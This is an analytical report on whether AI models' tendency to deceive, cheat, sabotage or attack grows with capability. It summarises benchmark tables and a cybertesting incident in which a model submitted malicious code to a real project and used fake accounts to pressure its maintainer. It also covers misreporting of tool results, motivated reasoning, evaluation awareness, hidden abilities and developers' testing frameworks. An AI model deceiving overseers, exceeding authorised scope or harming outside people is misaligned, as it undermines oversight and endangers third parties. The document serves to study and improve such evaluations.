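Researchers can give several AI models the same job hundreds of times and compare how often each misbehaves, which nobody could do with dictators' armies. But these tests measure behaviour rather than incentives, and the models that companies release differ in much more than capability. Developers train them on different data, reward them for different things and put different amounts of work into teaching them honesty. If a stronger model behaves worse than a weaker one, the cause may be its capability or its training.

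### Deception in everyday work

In *DecepEval*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) came close to testing the invoice assistant's slanted report. They gave nine models 1,532 tasks from 28 professional fields. They count an agent as deceptive if it misrepresents facts available to it, such as by claiming to have downloaded a file after a tool reported that the file doesn't exist. Every task has a neutral version and an "induced" version, which adds a threat, a reward, lax checking or a demand that conflicts with honesty. The two versions are otherwise identical, so the difference in results shows the effect of the inducement. Another AI model judged the results, and on a sample of 100 it agreed with human judges 97% of the time.

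Each task involves using tools and reporting the results, writing code that must pass tests, or managing a long project in which new facts keep arriving. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which each model deceived, first in the neutral version and then in the induced one.

| Model | Tool use | Coding | Long projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 → 67 | 13 → 28 | 55 → 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11 → 36 | 22 → 68 | 53 → 79 |
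| Claude Opus 5 | 9 → 36 | 20 → 64 | 58 → 83 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 19 → 78 | 7 → 44 | 51 → 99 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 24 → 81 | 4 → 22 | 22 → 99 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5 → 46 | 11 → 27 | 6 → 85 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 → 37 | 2 → 32 | 2 → 48 |
| Grok 4.5 | 6 → 55 | 5 → 40 | 3 → 100 |
| GLM 5.3-Flash | 5 → 27 | 2 → 11 | 33 → 94 |

Xu and colleagues measured each model's capability by its score on a separate benchmark that resembled the type of task. In tool use, higher-scoring models generally deceived less when they had an inducement, but in coding they tended to deceive slightly more. On long projects, so many models deceived nearly every time that capability could make little visible difference.

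The trend between coding skill and deception is weak and differs between model families. Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 deceived more than twice as often as the smaller Haiku 4.5, but DeepSeek's V4-Pro deceived half as often as the lighter V4-Flash. At similar levels of coding skill, Claude models deceived more than GPT models. A slight upward trend across all nine models could therefore reflect which companies' models happen to have high coding scores.

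Among the Claude models, the coding rate rises from 28% for Haiku 4.5 to 68% for Sonnet 5, then falls to 64% for Opus 5. That drop of four percentage points could easily be chance, because there are only about 510 tasks of each type on average. Haiku 4.5 also belongs to an older generation, so it differs from the other two in training as well as size.

Xu and colleagues found that deception clearly rose and then fell as they added inducements. Opus 5 deceived in 9% of neutral tool-use tasks and in 58.7% when they offered it a reward. They then added pressure, conflicting demands and lax checking in turn, after which the rate had fallen to 19.3% and outright refusals had risen from 24.2% to 57.0%. Each addition gave the model another reason or opening to deceive, so its behaviour didn't simply follow what it stood to gain. Xu and colleagues suggest that the combination made the manipulation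 obvious enough to trigger the model's safety training. They tested only one model and one order of inducements.

### When the task is too hard

Capability also matters in relation to the difficulty of the work. Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, gave 16 models puzzles that contained no inducement to deceive. Each puzzle lists which people can contact which others and asks whether one person can reach another through a chain of contacts. A follow-up question covers a short piece of the same chain. A model that gets the long question wrong and the short one right has contradicted something it apparently knows, so Wu and colleagues define a "deceptive behaviour score" as

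$$\delta = \Pr(\text{wrong on the long question and right on the short one}).$$

A model could also get a high $\delta$ just by guessing at hard puzzles. The researchers therefore use a second score to measure whether the model errs more in one direction, such as by inventing links more often than it overlooks them. They treat high values of both scores as evidence of deception. For most models, both scores rose as the puzzles got harder, and greater capacity didn't always lower them.

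These scores are weak evidence of deception, because a model that loses track of a long chain and assumes it is complete would score high on both without hiding anything. Still, task difficulty complicates every comparison of models on a fixed set of tasks. If models misreport mainly when the work is too hard for them, a stronger model will look more honest on the old tasks but may be no more honest on the harder ones that people then give it.

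### Different measures, different trends

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) checked whether AI models cheated in its tests of hacking skill. Every model in the analysis tried to cheat some of the time, and more capable models did not clearly cheat more or less often. The institute concludes that the details of training, including alignment training, substantially affect cheating.

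A model's rank also depends on the test. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest average rate of induced deception in the table above, at 39%. But *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR, an independent evaluator, recorded more cheating from it than from any other public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up.

Sabotage tests of Anthropic's models show different trends on different measures. UK AISI tests whether models doing coding work inside a simulated AI company undermine AI safety research, which developers need to oversee their systems. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, reports no confirmed sabotage by four models, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 often refused to do the work. In later tests, UK AISI saw no spontaneous sabotage from Claude Opus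 4.7 or Mythos Preview either, and both refused far less often than earlier models. But Mythos Preview continued sabotage already under way about twice as often as Opus 4.6 did.

### An attack on a real software project

UK AISI's most detailed comparison of models began with an accident during a test in July 2026. It gave several models a "capture-the-flag" challenge, in which a model tries to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The models had internet access, which was standard for these tests at the time, and the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks were off. In 10 of the 122 runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 acted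 this way in 9 of its 43 runs, which leaves 1 of the other models' 79 runs.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. It also tried to trick other people's AI coding assistants. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted. The fake accounts were an attempt to manipulate the maintainer, who could reject the code but wasn't an overseer of Mythos 5 and couldn't have switched it off.

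Mythos 5 had described its targets as "personas", as if the organisers of the challenge had invented them. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated whether this was a reasonable mistake. On long tasks, an agent periodically replaces its history with a summary. They took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. Then they let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator in place of the internet. Separately, they asked it whether continuing would harm a real person.

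With about four pieces of added information, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But when it went on with the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 pieces. After Järviniemi and colleagues added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Other models behaved similarly. Six of the seven in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would hurt real people. Only Opus 5.5 never attacked. The gap between answers and actions depended partly on how the question was worded. When the models were asked just whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young had argued that a model's answers about its behaviour are a poor guide to what it does at work. These results are much better evidence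 for that view than they had, because the answers and actions came from the same model at the same point in the same task.

#### Why weakness doesn't explain the errors

Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument that models made about whether the maintainer was simulated. All of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which gave the models a justification for carrying on. In 90% of its answers about this, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence, although many human developers keep such files. It occasionally cited a message that it had posted itself.

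Mythos 5 made more of these errors than less capable Claude models did. If the errors came from a lack of skill, a more capable model should make fewer of them, and some should point the other way. Järviniemi and colleagues call the pattern "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training favoured models whose reasoning reached whatever conclusion let them finish the task, but they acknowledge that their evidence is indirect because they couldn't examine the training.

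The same habit leaves overseers less well informed, whatever the model's aim. Anthropic examined a similar incident and found that its own monitoring would probably have missed it because the model's reasoning made its actions sound legitimate.

### The same temptation in a hundred scenarios

Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios to find out how common such attacks are. Each scenario gave the model a cybersecurity challenge with a specified target and a record of failed attempts. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

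| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |

The rates for OpenAI's models rise with each release. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of 0%, 6% and 29% for the same three models in an earlier round of the same evaluation.

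The models' reasoning suggests that capability contributed to this rise. When they didn't go through with an attack, GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, while GPT-6 Astra mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. In terms of Clark's formula, GPT-5.5 may have refrained because its chance of success was low. The same may be true of Opus 4.8, which also cited obstacles. It reached its reasoning limit in 153 of 200 runs, so its rate might have been higher than 8% in a longer test.

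GPT-6 Astra also asked for permission more often than its predecessors. In the ten scenarios that had produced the most misconduct in early tests, it asked about a specific action in 82% of runs, while the two older models never asked. It always received the same automated reply, which told it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as permission. In the off-switch models, an agent that asks leaves the decision to a person, but here no person decided and the model sometimes went ahead. Souly and colleagues made the instructions clearer by adding the line "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", and attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

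Across the Claude models, the rate seems to follow a hump, rising from 8% for Opus 4.8 to 60% for Mythos 5 and then falling to one run in 300 for Mythos 5.1. Capability is unlikely to have caused so large a fall between two versions of the same model. Anthropic may have changed the training in ways that made the later models safer, but those models also suspected much more often that they were being tested.

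### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues looked for two kinds of suspicion because they distort the results in opposite directions. A model that suspects a test of its alignment may behave better than it would in real use, which would make its measured rate of misconduct too low. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may see no harm in an attack, so its measured rate may be too high.

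Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked it afterwards what the evaluation was for, it identified such a test 45% of the time. The newer Claude models did both much more often. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models. The true rate for GPT-6 Astra may therefore be lower than 32%, and the true rates for the newest Claude models may be higher than those in the table.

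Evaluation awareness can produce a hump all by itself. Suppose a model would attack at a rate $t$ if it suspected nothing, never attacks when it suspects a test, and suspects one with probability $a$, whether or not it would otherwise attack. The measured rate is then

$$t(1 - a).$$

In an invented example, three models of increasing capability never attack when they suspect a test. The weakest would otherwise attack in 8% of runs, and it never suspects a test. The other two would otherwise attack in 60% of runs, but the middle one suspects a test 2% of the time and the strongest 99%. A tester would measure attack rates of 8%, 59% and 0.6%, although the strongest model is as willing to attack as the middle one.

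Under the formula, if Mythos 5.1 were as willing to attack as Mythos 5, it would have to suspect a test in about 99.5% of runs to bring the rate down from 60% to 0.3%. Some of the improvement is therefore likely to be real, unless the suspicion arises mainly in runs where the model would otherwise attack. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit the fall to better alignment. Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the fall, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

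Counting suspicions in a model's written reasoning may be inconclusive, because some awareness never appears there. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding about Claude Opus 4.8. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor that reads the model's internal activity detected signs that the model was taking a grader into account, even where the instructions didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

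Misconduct still matters when a model suspects it is in a simulation. OpenAI found that models expressed such suspicions in 0.76% of its internal traffic, even though that traffic was real work. Mythos 5 called its targets simulated while it attacked a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model has described its surroundings as fake.

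#### Suppressing awareness inside a model

Researchers can also use a technique called steering to change what a model represents internally. They find a pattern of activity that corresponds to an idea, such as "somebody is grading this", and push the model's activity away from that pattern while it works. If misconduct rises when they suppress the model's awareness of being tested, its earlier good behaviour depended partly on that awareness.

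Højmark and colleagues describe a related experiment in which Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguished tasks that were easy to cheat on from tasks that weren't. This distinction grew during training, as did reasoning about graders that the model never wrote down. Steering against the representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered the reward it earned in training. But lower reward could mean that the model cheated less or that it worked less well, and thinking about a grader isn't quite the same as suspecting an alignment test. Suppressing awareness of testing in Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 and running them through the hundred scenarios again would test the disputed improvement more directly.

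### Comparing stages of one training run

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it. Two checkpoints from one run share the same design, starting point and training recipe, but the later one has had more of the training. Comparing them avoids most of the differences that make it hard to compare a Claude model with a GPT model, or even two Claude models.

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI used checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They wanted to measure "reward-seeking", which means doing whatever the model believes its grader will reward. This is difficult because a model that cares about honesty and a model that cares about its score behave the same way as long as the grader rewards honesty.

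Their solution was to change what the model believes about the grader. They made two copies of each checkpoint and trained both on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. The documents for one copy implied that the grader prefers some feature $f$ while another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The documents for the other copy reversed these preferences. If $R$ is how often a copy shows the feature, the measure is

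$$R(\text{grader prefers } f) - R(\text{grader prefers the opposite}).$$

A positive result means the model sides with the grader. The model is also less likely to recognise a test if it learns what the grader wants from training documents rather than from a prompt. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained to please a known authority. On short programming tasks, it identified the right authority each time.

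In one experiment, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest and could complete its task only by being dishonest. The table shows how often it broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise more often than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded results, and less often when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Someone who tested both checkpoints only in the second case would conclude that further training had made the model more honest, and would miss that it had become much less honest in the first. The direction of the trend depends on what the model believes its grader rewards, which ordinary tests neither control nor measure.

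Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose during training, though the rise varied by task. When they set other authorities against each other, such as users against EU law, the model's choices changed comparatively little. This suggests that the training made the model more responsive to graders in particular, not just to any documents it had read.

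A single training run still doesn't isolate the effect of capability. As training continues, a model becomes more skilled and also gains more experience of being graded, and either could make it side with the grader. Another of their experiments shows that what training rewards can matter a great deal by itself. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 in a version of the same model that had learned to cheat on tests.

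*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, so this doesn't show which feature of o3's training mattered, but it does show that more reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily make a model seek reward.

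### Why a trait spreads during training

In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research proposed a mathematical account of how such traits spread, called Trait Selection Decomposition. It predicts that, with the same total amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward.

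Developers often vary the training to stop a model from learning narrow tricks, but this could favor the general habit of working out what the grader will reward. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts in training, spread evenly over 10 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind has 1,000 chances to earn a reward. If the developers spread the same attempts over 1,000 kinds of task, the trick has only 10 chances, while the general habit still has 10,000.

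*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks such changes with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. Let $z$ measure how strongly an output shows some trait, and let $w$ be how strongly training reinforces that output, scaled so that the average is 1. The average level of the trait then changes by

$$\Delta\bar{z} = \operatorname{Cov}(w, z) + \mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z].$$

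The covariance is positive if outputs with more of the trait earn more reinforcement. The other term covers changes in the trait within outputs of the same kind.

Suppose that half of the invoice assistant's reports are slanted, and that training reinforces these with a weight of 1.2 and the honest ones with 0.8. The covariance between slant and weight is 0.1, so after one round 60% of reports are slanted. The increase would be the same even if the slanted reports were reinforced more only because the assistant happened to pay more invoices in those runs. This is called "hitchhiking", where a trait spreads because it occurs alongside something useful.

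In one experiment, researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model on school mathematics problems, with a reward that depended only on correct answers, and tracked 15 features of its internal activity. They trained only the layers after the one where they measured the features, so a given text always produced the same measurements. This made the second term in the equation zero, and the features could change only if the model wrote different texts. Over 20 training steps, the features changed much as the equation predicted.

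The model's answers kept improving after the features had levelled off. A trait and a skill can therefore stop changing together within a single run, so we can't infer one from even a perfect record of the other.

On this account, a hump could also arise in a model that never works out what it would gain by deceiving anyone. Slanted reports might get less reward than honest ones while the model is too clumsy to fool its grader, more once it can, and less again once it does the work well. The covariance would then go from negative to positive and back, and the model would slant its reports less, then more, then less again. No experiment has yet followed a model through all three stages.

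### Which results trace a curve

To find a hump or a U in the effect of capability, researchers need to compare models at three or more capability levels that were trained the same way and suspect a test to the same degree. None of these studies meets all the conditions. The Claude models in the hundred scenarios have the right shape, but their training and their awareness of being tested changed along with their capability. Their order of release also doesn't match their order of capability, since Mythos 5 is more capable than some of the other Claude models.

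Differences in training can't explain the hump in Opus 5's deception, because a single model produced all of it. The hump appeared as the number of inducements varied, so it doesn't show how deception changes between weaker and stronger models. The closest result to a U-shape is the rate of induced deception by Claude models on long projects, which falls from 97% for Haiku 4.5 to 79% for Sonnet 5, then rises to 83% for Opus 5. That rise is small, and one more generation of models could erase or extend it.

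Most of the other comparisons show only that products differ. The rise across three OpenAI models is the steadiest pattern, and the obstacles that GPT-5.5 cited plausibly explain why capability would produce it. But OpenAI also changed its training between releases, and GPT-6 Astra's belief that its surroundings were fake may have inflated the last figure. The o3 experiment controls for differences between products, but its test of broken promises covers only two checkpoints, so it can show a rise or a fall but not a reversal.

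Researchers could separate the effects of capability from those of training by comparing models of different sizes trained with the same rewards, and equally skilled models trained with different rewards. Only a developer, or someone with a developer's access, can build these models. UK AISI had access to Mythos 5's full reasoning but still couldn't tell what had gone wrong in its training.

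## Whether safety at one capability level carries over to another

Nobody can test every model with every kind of access, so overseers must judge some agents by tests of others. A company that trusts this year's invoice assistant because last year's behaved well makes an upward inference, from a weaker agent to a stronger one. If it tests its best assistant and then sells a cheaper, less capable version untested, it makes a downward inference. It may also infer that a medium-sized model is safe because a small one and a large one both did well in testing.

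Call a level of capability safe if no kind of interference has a positive net gain there, and suppose for now that tests always reveal this correctly. What a safe result implies about other agents then depends on how the net gain changes with capability:

| Net gain as capability rises | Agents weaker than a safe one | Agents stronger than a safe one | Agents between two safe ones |
|---|---|---|---|
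| Only rises | Safe | Unknown | Safe |
| Only falls | Unknown | Safe | Safe |
| Hump-shaped | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| U-shaped | Unknown | Unknown | Safe |

The usual assumption is that an agent's incentive to manipulate its overseers only grows with its influence. If so, a finding that one agent is safe also applies to weaker agents, because they have even less to gain from manipulation. The finding can't be assumed to apply to stronger agents, which may have enough influence to benefit from manipulating their overseers.

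If the net gain from manipulation follows a hump, the other two inferences fail as well. The strongest assistant may be safe only because it makes so few errors, and a weaker one that makes more could still gain by hiding them. If the net gain follows a U shape, a safe result for a mid-level assistant doesn't show that a weaker or stronger one is safe. But two safe results do show that any assistant between them in capability is safe, because the net gain can't rise and then fall along a U.

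Finding that an agent is unsafe supports different conclusions from finding that one is safe. If the incentive to interfere only grows as agents get stronger, then every agent stronger than one that has the incentive also has it. If the incentive rises and then falls, and two agents have it, then every agent between them has it too. If it falls and then rises, some agents between them may be safe.

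### Conditions that would restore an inference

Overseers rarely know the shape of the whole curve, but knowing how its sign can change would be enough. If the net gain from manipulation can change sign only from negative to positive as capability rises (the single-crossing condition), then safety at one level implies safety at every lower level, even if the curve rises and falls along the way. Inferring safety at higher levels requires the opposite condition, that the net gain can change sign only from positive to negative.

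Inferring safety between two tested levels requires a weaker assumption than inferring it above or below a tested level. The net gain from each kind of interference must change sign at most once as capability rises, but the change can be in either direction, and the direction can differ between manipulation, removal and bypass. If manipulation had a negative net gain at both tested levels but a positive one somewhere between them, the sign would have changed twice.

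To justify the downward inference, overseers could try to show that, as capability increases, what an agent risks and gives up by interfering never grows relative to what it could recover. An assistant that becomes very reliable violates this condition because it has little left to recover. The downward inference is therefore weakest when a company's best model is safe because it does good work, which is also when the company is most likely to trust the whole product line.

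Carroll and colleagues proved that, under a certain condition, an incentive to influence people persists at every sufficiently long horizon. Their theorem can therefore show that some untested agents are unsafe. But when the condition fails, long horizons aren't necessarily safe. For example, a system that knows when the interaction will end gains by switching to clickbait at the last step, even though clickbait doesn't meet the condition.

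### How far a test reaches

A limit on how fast the net gain can change would support all three inferences over short distances, whatever the shape of the curve. Suppose a test shows that the net gain $R$ at capability $s$ is $-m$, where $m$ is the safety margin, and that the net gain can't change by more than $K$ per unit of capability. At a distance $x$ from the tested level,

$$R(s \pm x) \leq -m + Kx,$$

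which is zero or less as long as $x \leq m/K$. The test covers that distance in both directions.

With a margin of 2 and a maximum slope of 1, a test covers 2 units on either side. Two such tests at capabilities of 10 and 15 cover 8 to 12 and 13 to 17. That leaves a gap from 12 to 13 in which an agent could have an incentive to interfere. The incentive can't be large, because the net gain at the midpoint, 12.5, is at most $-2 + 2.5 = 0.5$. A third test at 12.5 would close the gap if it showed a margin of at least 0.5. But if each measured margin might be 0.5 too high, the first two tests cover only 1.5 units on either side, and the gap between them doubles.

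A developer moving up from lower capability levels can rely only on the lower test. From 10, it can build an agent at 12 and know in advance that the agent will be safe. If it goes straight to 15, the net gain could be as high as 3. A test may then show that the new agent is safe, but the developer will already have taken the risk of creating it.

Large margins don't help much if the curve is steep. In the first hump-shaped example, the weakest, middling and strongest assistants had net gains of −20, 40 and −10. If their capabilities are 0, 50 and 100, and straight lines connect the three points, the steepest slope is 1.2. The test of the weakest assistant then covers about 17 units of capability and the test of the strongest covers about 8, which leaves three-quarters of the range uncovered.

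Measuring $m$ and $K$ for a real model would be difficult. Most tests record how often a model misbehaves, which doesn't show what it stands to gain. Testers could try to find the margin by raising the stakes until the model starts to interfere. But when Xu and colleagues added inducements, Claude Opus 5's deception rose and then fell, and a result like that would make it hard to tell where the margin ended.

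A small value of $K$ isn't a safe default either. Attempted attacks in the hundred cybersecurity scenarios almost disappeared between Claude Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. A model's training or its awareness of a test can change a lot while its capability changes little. Access can also change in a single step, as when the invoice assistant receives the administrator password, and no bound on the slope against capability covers that.

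### When a falling curve is a warning

A capable agent may also behave well in a test because it is hiding something. Jermyn (2022), in *Smoke without fire is scary*, imagines an AI company that tests models of increasing size for abilities that would enable "deceptive alignment", in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue its own goals once deployed. These abilities include manipulating the people who give it feedback, knowing that it is in training, and planning beyond the current round of training. As the models get larger, their scores rise and then decline.

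The company could conclude that its largest models are the safest and build bigger ones, or that these models have become good enough at deception to hide their deception. Jermyn finds the second explanation more natural because abilities seldom get worse as models grow. There are known exceptions, and some problems may become easier with size because larger models understand more of what people want, but Jermyn wouldn't want to rely on that.

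To tell the two explanations apart, Jermyn proposes impairing the larger models, for example by randomly switching off parts of them. Damage shouldn't make a model more capable, so if its score for deceptive abilities goes up, it was probably holding back. The damage has to disrupt the model's ability to hide without destroying the abilities that it is hiding. The largest models may manage to hide them anyway, but those that were only just able to will slip. With invented scores out of 100, the result might look like this:

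| Model size | Normal score | Score when impaired |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 30 | 25 |
| 3 | 50 | 40 |
| 4 | 30 | 45 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |

When the models are damaged, the peak moves from size 3 to size 4. Damage still reveals nothing about the size 5 model, but its low score is now suspect too, because the size 4 model improved when damaged. This reasoning is weaker if testers measure misconduct instead of ability, because damage might break an honest habit that the model learned in training.

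Jermyn also suggests examining the model's internal workings and testing it on very different data, which might lead it to conclude that the test is over and stop pretending. A clever enough model could anticipate all of these checks. If it knows that developers distrust scores that rise and then fall, it can let its scores level off instead. Jermyn therefore proposes choosing a "trusted level" of deceptive ability, low enough that a model below it couldn't be fooling anyone, and not deploying models above it.

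#### The objection from conservation of expected evidence

Jermyn was responding to a prompt by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who had suggested that seeing the precursors of deception without deception is evidence of deception. One commenter, localdeity, objected that this breaks a rule of probability called conservation of expected evidence. Before a test, your confidence in a claim must equal the average of the confidence you would have after each possible result, weighted by how likely that result is. If finding deception would make you more confident that a model is deceptive, finding none must make you less confident.

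Another commenter, Ben, replied that there are more than two possibilities, since a deceptive model may be partly effective or very adept. TurnTrout answered that a test still either finds deception or doesn't, and asked for any set of prior probabilities under which both results would be evidence for the same conclusion. None exists, but Ben's distinction still matters. Suppose that, out of 1,000 models like the one being tested, 600 are honest, 300 are clumsy deceivers and 100 are skilled ones. The test catches 90% of the clumsy deceivers and 5% of the skilled ones, and never flags an honest model.

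| Type of model | Before the test | Test finds deception | Test finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| Clumsy deceiver | 300 | 270 | 30 |
| Skilled deceiver | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| Total | 1,000 | 275 | 725 |

A clean result lowers the overall probability that the model is deceptive from 40% to about 17% (125 in 725), as localdeity's rule requires. But it raises the probability that the model is a skilled deceiver, the most dangerous possibility, from 10% to about 13%.

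How reassuring a large model's clean test result is depends on how smaller models in the same family behaved. If they were caught deceiving, the large model is less likely to be honest and much less likely to be a clumsy deceiver. A clean result then does little to lower the probability of deception, because the test misses skilled deceivers. With 400 honest models, 100 clumsy deceivers and 500 skilled ones, for example, it lowers that probability from 60% to about 58% if the test catches 50% of the clumsy deceivers, and to about 56% if it catches 90% of them.

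A low score can itself be a warning if the test measures ability. Suppose testers ask the model to deceive a simulated manager as well as it can, and the trend among smaller models predicts a high score. An honest model would follow the trend 95% of the time, while a model that hides its ability in order to look harmless would deliberately score low 80% of the time. If 100 of 1,000 models are of the second kind and the rest are honest, 80 of the second kind and 45 honest ones score low. The probability that a model is of the second kind therefore rises from 10% to 64% after a low score and falls to about 2% after a high one. This obeys the rule, because the two results move the probability in opposite directions.

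Overseers therefore need to distinguish a fall in an agent's incentive to manipulate from a fall in its ability to do so. A very capable agent can lose the incentive, and its conduct may improve as a result, but it should still be able to manipulate when asked. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at secretly completing suspicious side tasks when told to, as one would expect of a model that wasn't hiding this skill. It also reported that the model's scores on two tests of knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction fell modestly during training, and that the declines were unexplained. Anthropic doesn't believe that the model was underperforming on purpose, but Jermyn would want testers to explain results like these.

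### When developers test again

Developers decide when to test again mainly by how much more capable a model has become. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a full assessment if a model was ahead of the last fully assessed model by a factor of four in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as extra computing power, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing.

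A factor of four is two doublings, so if anyone applied such a rule to the incentive to interfere, it would be safe only when the margin at the last test was at least twice the largest possible rise in net gain per doubling. Anthropic had earlier required a sixfold buffer between tested models and dangerous levels of capability. It dropped this requirement in 2024 because the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough for anyone to know how large the buffer should be.

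Under the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Between reports, it analyses a newly released model if it judges the model "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public, but the policy sets no fixed distance for this test. Anthropic has 30 days to analyse an internal model after finding that its risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of earlier models. A new model whose capabilities fall between those of two already analysed models can wait for the next regular report, which may treat similar models as a group.

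Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to calculating how long a safety margin will last from how fast capabilities are growing. Google DeepMind fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. It reassesses later versions only if they are materially more capable in a way that could undermine the case for accepting their risks. It sets alert thresholds below the critical capability levels, so that a model that improves between assessments should trigger a warning before it reaches a critical level. A buffer of 10 points, for example, would last five months if models gained 2 points a month, but only two and a half months if they gained 4. If faster progress makes the buffer too small, Google DeepMind may test more often or move the thresholds.

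The framework also includes something like Jermyn's trusted level. Google DeepMind tracks whether a model has enough stealth and awareness of its situation that the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google DeepMind considers a model below this and all the other thresholds an acceptable risk. Jermyn would withhold a model above the trusted level, while Google DeepMind carries out periodic risk assessments for a model above its threshold and may add safeguards.

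OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a dangerous threshold existing safeguards don't address. This includes significant changes in access to an existing model, such as releasing its weights, so an unchanged model can need a new assessment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also applies to some internal models because they might get around oversight.

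OpenAI states that if a model was below the "High" threshold, smaller, fine-tuned or compressed versions of it ordinarily need no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to think their capability has increased significantly. This is reasonable for capabilities, since if a model can't help build a weapon, a weaker copy probably can't either. But it would be a poor rule for behavior, because a smaller model can deceive more than its larger counterpart, as DeepSeek's V4-Flash did in Xu and colleagues' coding tasks.

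### What published safety cases assume

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report makes such an argument for Claude Opus 4.6, partly by reasoning upward from the previous model, Opus 4.5. People had used Opus 4.5 widely and sometimes for important work, so Anthropic would probably have seen warning signs if the model had been consistently pursuing dangerous goals. Opus 4.6 was similar in training and capability, so it was very unlikely to have such goals either.

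Anthropic warns that this is "not a fully general form of argument" and that it can't show all future Anthropic models will be safe. The argument requires that the earlier model had similar training and wasn't dramatically less capable, and that people had watched it closely without finding early signs of trouble. This is an informal slope bound, a limit on how fast a model's goals change as its training and capability change. If two models are close enough, their goals shouldn't differ much, and Anthropic thinks it would probably have caught a small change.

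Inferring that a new model is safe because the previous one was becomes less reliable each time the inference is repeated. If each step were 98% reliable, ten steps in a row would be only about 82% reliable. Each new model therefore needs its own track record before it can serve as evidence about the next. Anthropic also tested Opus 4.6 directly and argued that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from those tests.

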